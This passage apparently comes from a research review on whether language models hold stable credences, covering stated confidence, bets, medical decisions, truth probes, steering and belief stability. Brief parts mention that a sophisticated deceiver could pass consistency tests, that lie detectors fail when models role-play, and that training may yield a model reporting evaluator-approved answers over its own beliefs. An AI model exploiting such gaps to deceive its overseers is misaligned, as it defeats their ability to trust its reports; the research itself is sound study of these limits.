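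These results suggest that the more exact credence belongs to the instance (the model plus its current context) rather than to the model alone. The model still contributes a tendency to reach certain credences, since responses from a different passage had some predictive value. On an easy question, such as whether Paris is in France, every instance would presumably reach the same credence, so the distinction would hardly matter. In a difficult Werewolf game, two instances can disagree, as two people with the same education can.

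Even a single passage does not determine the credence, because half the variation remains among instances that share it. The prompt for the probability asked for more reasoning, so these instances can still give different probabilities. Smolin and Wilder mention a third candidate, the model while it plays a particular persona, but did not test it.

Researchers who ask for a number in one conversation and offer a bet in another are comparing two instances as well as two formats. If the instances reason first, their answers may differ by 14 points even if the format has no effect. A mismatch between the number and the bet would be better evidence against a stable credence if both requests followed the same passage of reasoning, or if the researchers averaged over many passages in each format. Models stronger than the two in this experiment may also reach more consistent conclusions from one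 passage to the next.

### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

If a stated probability is the credence behind a decision, the decision should add no information about the outcome beyond that probability. Suppose a model states a 40% chance of illness for each patient in a group. If 60% of those it diagnoses turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the others, the model must have used information that the 40% left out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* turns this idea into a test called sufficiency.

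A second test, monotonicity, checks whether the model moves towards actions that are more valuable if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. The researchers look for any set of values that would make the model's choices shift consistently, without assuming how much it values a correct diagnosis or dislikes a mistake.

The researchers proved that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour could come from a roughly rational agent that holds the stated probabilities. The agent may have any preferences about outcomes and may choose partly at random. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds those probabilities, and they note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

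The experiment covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases for each. In separate conversations, the models gave a probability and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers then tried to predict who was ill, using either the stated probability alone or the probability and the decision together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the average squared error.

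| Setting | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 9.9 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Colic | 6.9 | 6.3 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 4.9 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

In a separate statistical test, the decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and setting, though for GPT-5 and DeepSeek the amount was usually small, except in heart disease. Monotonicity was better supported. Choices shifted clearly in the right direction in nine combinations, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

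A model can fail sufficiency and still have a stable credence. Suppose its credence is 60% for some patients and 20% for others, but it sometimes states 40% for either kind by chance. If it diagnoses only the first kind, its decisions will distinguish patients for whom it stated the same number, even though, for each patient, a single credence produced both the number and the decision. Rounding has a similar effect. GPT-5's answers to an identical prompt varied substantially here, with a standard deviation of about 9 points even with high reasoning.

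Smolin and Wilder reduced this problem by repeating the sufficiency test with the belief they had inferred from all 16 responses. For capable models, the decisions then contained little information about the outcome beyond what the inferred belief provided. However, the inferred belief had an unfair advantage because the decision being tested was one of the 16 responses used to infer it.

The medical study also included a small format experiment. When the researchers told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did between repeats of the original prompt. Llama's changed by about 22 points, more than twice its usual variation, even though the instruction had nothing to do with the patient.

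### Bets against stated forecasts

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that decisions fit stated confidence much less well. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence by asking it for a probability and by using its token probabilities. Separately, they showed the model a market probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and asked it to bet.

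In one version, the model was supposed to use the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over many bets. If the model's probability of yes is p and the market's is a lower number m, the model should bet (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money on yes. For example, if the market's probability is 45.4% and the model's is 60%, the model should bet about $27 of every $100 it has. Most of the models could apply such rules to simple cases like a coin toss.

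On the real questions, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, since choosing a side only requires knowing which of two probabilities is higher.

The market probability is new evidence, but it doesn't easily explain these bets. A model that first said 30% and then saw a market probability of 45.4% might reasonably move to 40%, which would still favour a bet on no. Random variation could reverse the side when the two probabilities are close, but it would take something more, such as a systematic bias towards one side, to make a model bet on the wrong side more than half the time. The sample betting prompt that Pal and colleagues published illustrates the rule with a bet on yes, which may have encouraged bets on yes. The models mostly chose the same side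 when the researchers changed the betting rule, so the bets themselves were fairly stable.

Pal and colleagues' results can be consistent with Smolin and Wilder's. Suppose a model always bets as if its probability were 20 points higher than the number it states. Its bets and its stated numbers would still rank questions in the same order, so the fitted thresholds could account for the shift. But whenever its stated number was less than 20 points below the market's, it would bet yes when that number implied betting no. Capability probably matters too, since the models in Pal and colleagues' study are older than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's.

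In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models their answers were incorrect and recorded whether the models stuck to them. A model with a credence should stick to its more confident answers more often. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model stuck to the answers in it. Across four sets of questions, the correlation averaged 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

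The result also depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On short factual questions, the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.64 with sampling agreement and −0.89 with token probabilities. Each figure comes from only ten groups, so a few unusual groups can change it a lot, but the same behaviour can't match both measures.

Telling the three open models to state their confidence with their answers raised the correlation between their later behaviour and sampling agreement by 0.19 on average. A model may keep to a number once it has stated it, as one would expect if it constructs a credence when asked. Pal and colleagues think their measures of confidence are partly at fault, and the models may also have no fixed confidence that guides their actions. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

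### Confidence and readiness to commit

Stated confidence might predict decisions well because it measures something closer to a decision than to a probability. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests this in two stages. In the first, a model answers a question and, in a separate call, rates how likely its answer is to be right. In the second, it receives the question and its answer again and chooses whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The first stage does not mention this later choice.

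Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered without reasoning. They gave their confidence as one of ten labels, from "no chance" to "almost certain", and as a number from 0 to 100. The researcher also recorded the token probability of the chosen option, corrected for calibration. For each measure, the researcher calculated one AUROC for separating answers the model committed to from those it withheld, and another for separating right answers from wrong ones.

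The decision-truth gap is the difference between the two AUROCs. For labels, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across eight combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median was 0.02. Four reasoning models had a median gap of 0.16 for labels on questions that included very hard ones.

A gap of this kind doesn't by itself show that stated confidence isn't a credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in half its answers and 0.8 in the rest, is perfectly calibrated, and withholds every answer below 0.7. Its credences predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1. But they predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because some of the answers at 0.8 are wrong and many of those at 0.6 are right. Even ideal credences can therefore produce a gap of 0.38 between the two AUROCs, which is larger than any the study found.

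To address this problem, the researcher tried to remove the part of stated confidence that reflects evidence for the answer, by estimating each label from the token probability and keeping only the difference between the label and the estimate. In the models without reasoning, this difference still predicted decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. When the researcher instead removed from token probability whatever it shared with the labels, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and decisions (0.63).

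The labels therefore contain something that affects the model's behaviour but isn't consistently related to whether its answers are right. This is weaker evidence against a credence than it may seem, because false beliefs also guide behaviour. If a model has too high a credence in its answers about canals, it will state high confidence in them, show them to the user and often be wrong. We would expect the same error in both the stated confidence and the decision if a single mistaken credence produced both.

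The contrast with token probability is also less clear in reasoning models. Such a model's reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the token probability of the final answer reflects little of any earlier uncertainty. In four of seven comparisons, stated confidence was a better predictor than token probability of whether a reasoning model was right.

In the same experiment, labels, numbers and token probabilities contained much of the same information about the models' decisions, but the most informative format for stated confidence differed between models. Labels were more informative than numbers for the Gemma models, but less informative for GPT-4o and Qwen 3. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, while its labels still helped to predict its decisions. The model's state evidently varied in ways that its numbers,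 nearly all at the top of the scale, could not show.

### Signals of commitment inside Gemma 4

The researcher looked for such a state in Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. A probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with only about 0.82 for the labels, numbers and token probabilities combined. A second probe, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached 0.66.

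Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the model makes the decision from nearly the same text that the probe's activations encode, whereas the correct answer depends on facts about the world. The directions the two probes used were almost unrelated, which is more informative. A probe at the end of the question reached only 0.68, so the signal for the decision formed mostly after the answer and reflects more than how difficult the question looks.

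The decision signal fell into two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, and the model later withheld 15.3%. A credence that varied smoothly from doubtful to certain would not normally produce two clusters. The pattern suggests that the model had nearly settled whether it would stand by an answer before being asked.

To test for a causal role, the researcher used steering. They took the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, removed any overlap with the matching direction for token probability, and added the remainder to the activations while the model was deciding. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway.

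Adding the direction for token probability also changed how often the model abstained, consistent with earlier results in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The decision therefore seems to respond both to evidence for the answer and to something specific to stated confidence. But the researcher took the directions from one point in the process and added them at another, so the experiment shows that this kind of signal can change a decision, not that the model normally uses it to decide. The test was possible only in Gemma 4, because the two directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

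### A credence, a policy or both

Readiness to commit to an answer could be a credence or a policy, meaning a rule about when to act. The credence should change with evidence about the answer but not with how harmful a mistake would be, which should affect only the policy. For example, a doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis may prescribe a mild drug but refuse to operate, without becoming any less sure.

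GPT-4o's decisions depended on policy. It withheld 72% of its answers to one set of questions when the prompt included a warning to be cautious, and 35% without the warning. Under both prompts, the confidence that models had stated beforehand predicted their decisions better than the correctness of their answers did. The change was not purely one of policy, however, because the warning included a claim that some questions had no correct option. If true, that would be a good reason to have less confidence in an answer.

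Smolin and Wilder's strongest models look more like agents with a separate credence and policy. When the payoffs changed, their thresholds moved roughly as instructed, while one inferred belief still predicted their choices. A model with only a fixed readiness to act would make the same decision in the same case at every payoff. The two clusters in Gemma 4 look more like a policy, but no one varied the payoffs there. If the decisions changed with the payoffs while the clusters stayed the same, the clusters would probably not be the whole policy.

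A model trained to be cautious about medical questions might state low confidence in its medical answers and withhold them even when it has good evidence that they are right. The cause could be a mistakenly low credence in those answers or a reluctance to give medical advice, and the two-stage experiment would give the same result in either case. To tell them apart, researchers could offer the model a bet on whether a stranger's identical answer is right, which wouldn't require the model to give advice. The model would turn down good odds if its credence were too low, but accept them if it were only reluctant to give advice.

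Researchers could also reverse the payoffs. The bets in Smolin and Wilder's study pay only if the event happens, so belief in the event and a general readiness to say yes both favour accepting. If a bet paid only when the model's answer was wrong, high credence in the answer would be a reason to decline. A general readiness to say yes would still favour accepting, so the two explanations would predict opposite choices.

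## Probes and interventions on internal states

The tests so far mostly infer a model's credences from its responses. With open models, researchers can also look for a credence in the activations, which they can read with probes and change with steering.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token, usually several thousand numbers long. Researchers build probes for truth using only these numbers as input.

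1. They give the model many sentences that they have labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya".
2. They record the activations at the end of each sentence in one layer. Activations depend only on the text up to that point, so the end is where they can reflect the whole sentence.
3. They adjust the probe until its output, a number from 0 to 1, is as close as possible to the labels.
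4. They test the probe on new sentences.

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's output rises as the activations move along it.

If a probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about truth, but the model may not use it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's stated confidence from its activations at several points in the text, but steering at some of those points had no effect on that confidence.

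Another problem is that researchers can't label sentences with the model's credences, because those are what they are trying to find. They can label sentences as true or false instead, but a probe trained on those labels estimates how likely a sentence is to be true given the activations. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of a large group of sentences, of which only 70% are true. If the activations don't distinguish between these sentences, a good probe will give 0.7 for all of them, which is better calibrated than the model's credence but doesn't measure it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares this to forecasting stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts aren't the uncle's opinion, even though they depend entirely on his advice. Training a probe on the confidence a model states avoids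 this problem, but the probe may then detect only how the model tends to report confidence.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives examples of information that models represent but don't use well. The study compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, with and without negation, but several base models gave poor answers. Post-training fixed those answers. When the task was to tell human writing from AI writing, post-training made the answers worse on average, although probes separated the two well.

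In a pilot for the same study, four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and rated their confidence. No model identified more than 16% of the AI messages with any version of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always answered "human", but its confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Its ratings therefore contained information that was mostly missing from its judgements.

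### Probes that fail on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann drew their warning about relying on accuracy alone from testing Azaria and Mitchell's method on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They trained probes on simple sentences about animals, cities, inventions and other subjects, then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers.

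| Test sentences | Extra training | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | None | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | The original sentences, and negated ones about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that the probes could have learned instead of truth, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. More varied training sentences would rule out some of these. But researchers can only use sentences whose truth they are sure of, and most such sentences are also commonly believed.

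Doing without labels did not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe's outputs for a pair are p and q, its penalty is:

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero when the outputs add up to 1, as coherent probabilities should. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But the penalty is 0.16 for outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 and only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so the method pushes the probe towards extreme outputs whatever the model's credences are. At best, the method can find which sentence in a pair the model gives more credence. In this test it was right only 50% to 57% of the time, mostly because the probes detected which sentence contained the negation.

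Later work has had more success with negation. *Truth is Universal* describes a classifier built for both affirmative and negated sentences that is 94% accurate on simple statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of four newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4. These probes got negated sentences almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 but classified them well in the middle layers. The early layers seem to mix truth with whether the sentence contains a negation. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used layers near the end of their model. Their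 use of an older model may also have contributed.

Poulis and colleagues found that their probes for truth generalised poorly to statements that required counting or several steps of arithmetic. The direction of the probe also changed when the prompt told the model to judge whether the statement was correct. A probe trained with one prompt may therefore be inaccurate for the same model with another prompt, which matters for any experiment that compares question formats.

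*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared published truth probes with classifiers that saw only the words of each sentence. Many of the early-layer probes of Ghosh and colleagues did poorly in this comparison. The truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers reached 97% accuracy on Spanish–English translations, against 49% for the word-only classifiers. But a probe trained only on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y" was right 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

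Probes can also fail when models role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tested could not reliably identify the false answers, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 open models and concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

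### Whether a model stores its confidence before the request

A model might compute its confidence in an answer only when asked, using the question and answer earlier in the text. Or it might compute its confidence automatically as it finishes the answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues tested these hypotheses, mainly in Gemma 3 27B.

The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer the model had given earlier, a line break, and a request to choose one of ten confidence labels. It ended with a colon, after which the model gave the label. The activations at the line break can't depend on the request, which comes later. If steering them changes the label, the model must already have computed something there that affects its stated confidence.

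To find a steering direction, the researchers took 25 correct answers that the model had labelled "almost certain" and 25 it had labelled "no chance", then subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. Since all 50 answers were correct, the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the point just before the answer. The signal therefore seems to form next to the answer and reach the final colon in later layers, as the storage hypothesis predicts.

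Three other interventions gave similar results.

- **Restoring activations:** When the researchers replaced the answer with an uninformative average, the stated confidence fell to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token recovered none.
- **Swapping activations:** Moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects went beyond those of swaps between questions with similar confidence.
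- **Blocking connections:** Preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of responses, no more than in a control test. With a shorter prompt that asked for a single digit, preventing it from drawing on the line break changed about 21%.

The effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the main, but not the only, route to stated confidence in these settings. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, disrupting the activations at the line break made no difference. The written reasoning also contained information about confidence, so the model could probably have used that instead.

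These results are good evidence that asking for confidence does not create it. They don't show that the model had a credence in an answer before it received the question, since the signal appears only after the answer. The model may still construct its confidence, but if so, it does this in response to the question, not the confidence format. The prompt also began by mentioning an answer the model had given earlier, which may itself have led the model to evaluate that answer.

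The line break mattered in all three formats tested, which were the ten labels, a number from 0 to 100, and a single digit. The text before the line break was the same in each format, so the activations there were identical for a given question and answer. Any effect of format must therefore arise later, when the model uses those activations. Different formats could use different parts of them, with one stored signal affecting labels and another affecting gambles. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this, because they studied each format separately and did not try to steer numbers with a direction found using labels. They also did not test intervals, frequencies or gambles.

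The same study suggests how reliable stated confidence is within a single format. Gemma labelled its confidence once with the instructions before the question and once with them after the answer. The two sets of labels correlated at 0.63, even though the model always gave its most probable output. If 0.63 is the format's reliability, then by Spearman's formula two such formats can correlate at 0.63 at most, just above the 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues required.

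The stored signal also contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's stored confidence can still be wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for separate signals of accuracy and stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One probe used activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts. Another predicted the number from 0 to 100 that the model gave when asked to estimate its chance of solving the problem, but not to solve it. With Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained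 up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

Miao and Ungar found that the two directions were nearly at right angles in every layer. The cosine similarity between the directions was always below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite.

Two probes can have orthogonal directions and still produce correlated outputs. Suppose one activation equals the model's credence plus some noise, and another equals the same credence plus independent noise. If each probe reads only one of these activations, the cosine similarity between their directions is 0. But if each noise term has the same variance as the credence, the probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.5.

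Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each quantity. After all ten accuracy directions were removed, the probe kept 96% to 99% of its ability to predict stated confidence. The two sets of directions were also about as far apart as random sets. The best-matched combinations of directions had correlations of up to 0.40, so the quantities were somewhat related, but the separation is unlikely to be an artefact of choosing a single direction for each.

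The researchers then tried to change the stated confidence by steering. To find a steering direction, they added notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to assume the answer was probably wrong, and compared the model's activations when it stated high and low confidence. The table shows the average stated confidence on mathematics problems at the strongest steering settings each way.

| Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
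|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

A direction derived from mathematics problems also changed the models' confidence on trivia questions. Steering toward higher confidence raised Llama's average from 24% to 77%, but Qwen's only from 59% to 64%.

This direction may represent something other than confidence. The notes told the models what kind of number to give, so steering may have acted like an instruction to give a high or low number, without changing the models' confidence. The notes were also the same for easy and hard questions, so a direction based on them need not correlate with accuracy, even in a model with accurate credences.

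Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the model's stated confidence on each question. This cut Mistral's calibration error from 35.1 percentage points to 3.3. The steered numbers are much more useful, but they aren't necessarily better reports of the model's credences, because the target for each one came from a probe trained on the model's actual accuracy.

The prompt also changed how the model's internal signals for confidence and accuracy were related, not merely the wording of its output. Miao and Ungar computed a direction for each signal from differences between average activations. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions rose as high as 0.26. When the same prompt also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest that the effort of a hard problem raises the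 model's stated confidence instead of lowering it.

### One badly reported credence or two other quantities

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the necessary information but fail to report it. On this reading, the accuracy signal is something like a credence, and the stated number is a poor measure of it. Another possibility is that neither signal is a credence. The accuracy signal could represent how difficult a question looks, and the other signal how confident the reply should sound.

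Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion can be used to choose between these readings. If the accuracy signal is a credence, changing it should affect which gambles the model accepts, when it checks its work and when it declines to answer. Miao and Ungar steered only along the direction for stated confidence, so their experiments don't show whether changing the accuracy signal has these effects.

The signal behind stated confidence could also be a credence that is wrong. In Gemma 3, a signal of this kind formed before the model was asked for its confidence, and in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, steering with a related signal changed whether Gemma 4 withheld its answers. But the two studies of stated confidence may have found different signals, because they asked for different probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues asked how likely it was that an answer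 the model had already given was correct (P(True)), while Miao and Ungar asked how likely the model was to be able to solve a problem (P(IK)).

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that the confidence labels four models gave and their token probabilities each helped predict which questions the models would decline, even after accounting for the other. Two separate quantities could produce this result, but so could a single credence that both measures track with noise, because each measure would then correct some of the other's errors.

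Laubrock's experiment shows that a small amount of training can change the link between a model's internal information and its answers. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to the training data made the model better at identifying AI writing in newspapers and textbooks, but reversed its judgements of chat messages. The probes for the texts themselves changed little. A model can therefore keep its information and learn to report it badly, which makes a faulty report more plausible, although the experiment doesn't show that the information is a credence.

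### Graded belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, study stability in a different sense. For them, a belief is stable if it persists when the model considers it together with other claims that the model does not reject. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. The graded stability of a belief P is:

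γ(P) = (number of other claims x for which Pr(P given x) is above t) / (number of other claims x)

The other claims are those that the model believes or has no view on, and t is the threshold for belief. If the model's credence that the Corinth Canal opened in 1893 would stay above t given 150 of 200 other claims, the belief's stability is 0.75.

Dies and colleagues measured these quantities with probes. One probe classified statements as true, false or neither. Its training examples for "neither" were sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". A statement counted as a belief if "true" was the most probable category. The threshold was the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. They estimated the probability of P given x by applying another probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

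They tested 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters on three subjects. The figures in the table are medians across the models.

| Measure | City locations | Medical uses of drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Variation in stability explained by belief probability | 46% | 39% | 47% |
| Typical change needed to make the probabilities coherent | 1.5 points | 5.2 points | 6.2 points |

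The strength of a belief therefore explains less than half of the variation in its stability. Measurement error must account for some of the rest, but the same claims also tended to be unusually stable or fragile, given their probability, across models, with a typical correlation between two models of 0.23 to 0.31. Because every model was given the same sentences, this similarity could come from the wording as well as from similar relations among the models' beliefs.

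The researchers also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, and challenged the model three times on each. In each subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models. The typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points, and it was clearly above zero in 11 of 36 cases. This is weak evidence that the probes measure something that affects the models' answers.

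A model with a stable credence, as defined here, can still have a low γ, because the other claims may be relevant evidence. Learning that the canal opened in 1882 should reduce anyone's credence that it opened in 1893, but learning that Surat is in India is no reason to doubt that Paris is in France. Dies and colleagues give every other claim equal weight, so their measure combines reasonable changes in credence with unreasonable ones. Counting only irrelevant claims would make the measure a more direct test of stability.

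Dies and colleagues also caution that their probabilities are estimates based on the model's representations, not direct observations of a single underlying credence. A second method of estimating the conditional probabilities produced a similar ranking of beliefs but stability values much closer to 1. Internal measures can therefore depend on the estimation method, much as stated confidence can depend on question format.

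### Why training for honesty would not settle the question

Developers could try to avoid these difficulties by training models to report their beliefs honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee this, even if the feedback is always correct during training. The model might learn to give its own best guess, or it might learn to give the answer the evaluator would approve. If the evaluator is always right during training, both policies produce the same answers then, but they can produce different answers later, on questions where the evaluator would be wrong.

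The theorem of Friedl and colleagues assumes that the model has well-defined credences, so it can't help establish whether models have them. It also defines honesty as giving the most probable answer, not as reporting the right degree of confidence. Still, by similar reasoning, if developers trained a model to express the same confidence in every question format, agreement between formats would become weaker evidence of a single credence, because the model might only have learned to match its responses. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine internal states.

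### A test across formats

For a decisive test, researchers would need to find an internal signal without relying on labels from any one format, then show that changing it shifts responses in all formats. A signal found using stated numbers might affect only the numbers a model states, while one found using gambles might reflect only caution about risk.

To look for the signal, researchers could write pairs of passages that give strong and weak support for the same claim in nearly the same words, then compare the model's activations before asking how confident it is. The pairs should include false claims with strong support, so that the signal follows the evidence rather than the truth. They should also cover negated claims, many subjects and different personas. Repeating a claim without giving any new reason to believe it should not change the signal.

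The researchers would then increase the signal for one claim, such as that the canal opened in 1893, and ask the model about that claim in each format, using a separate copy of the conversation each time. If the signal carries the model's credence, the responses should change as follows.

| Format | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Number or label | Higher confidence in 1893 |
| Interval | A narrower range around 1893 |
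| Frequency | A higher count, if the researchers raise the signal for every answer in the group |
| Bet that pays if 1893 is right | The model accepts worse odds |
| Bet that pays if 1893 is wrong | The model demands better odds |
| Repetition | The model answers 1893 more often when asked again |

The bet against 1893 controls for a model's general tendency to say yes. Repeated sampling is the hardest format to include, because a signal that forms only after the model answers can't explain why it chose that answer. A credence that also governed sampling would have to exist before the answer.

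If researchers have already estimated how each format converts credences into responses, they should be able to predict in which direction and by how much a change in the signal will shift the responses in every format. Raising the signal for 1893 should also lower the model's confidence in 1882, without affecting its confidence that Paris is in France. Changing the payoffs should alter the model's decisions but not the signal. Random changes of the same size to the model's internal state should have little effect, and removing the signal should make responses in every format less sensitive to evidence.

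A signal that changed the stated numbers and labels but not the choices between gambles would suggest a habit of reporting, while separate signals for descriptions and decisions would support fragmentation. Finding no common signal would be weaker evidence, because a single credence could span many positions and layers, as Magistral's confidence seems to.

Researchers could already run part of this test on Gemma 3. They have a direction, found using labels, that changes the model's stated confidence when they steer along it at the line break after an answer. They could apply the same amount of steering there, then ask for a number, an interval or a bet. The activations at the line break don't depend on the request that follows, so the intervention would be identical each time and any difference in its effect would come from the format.
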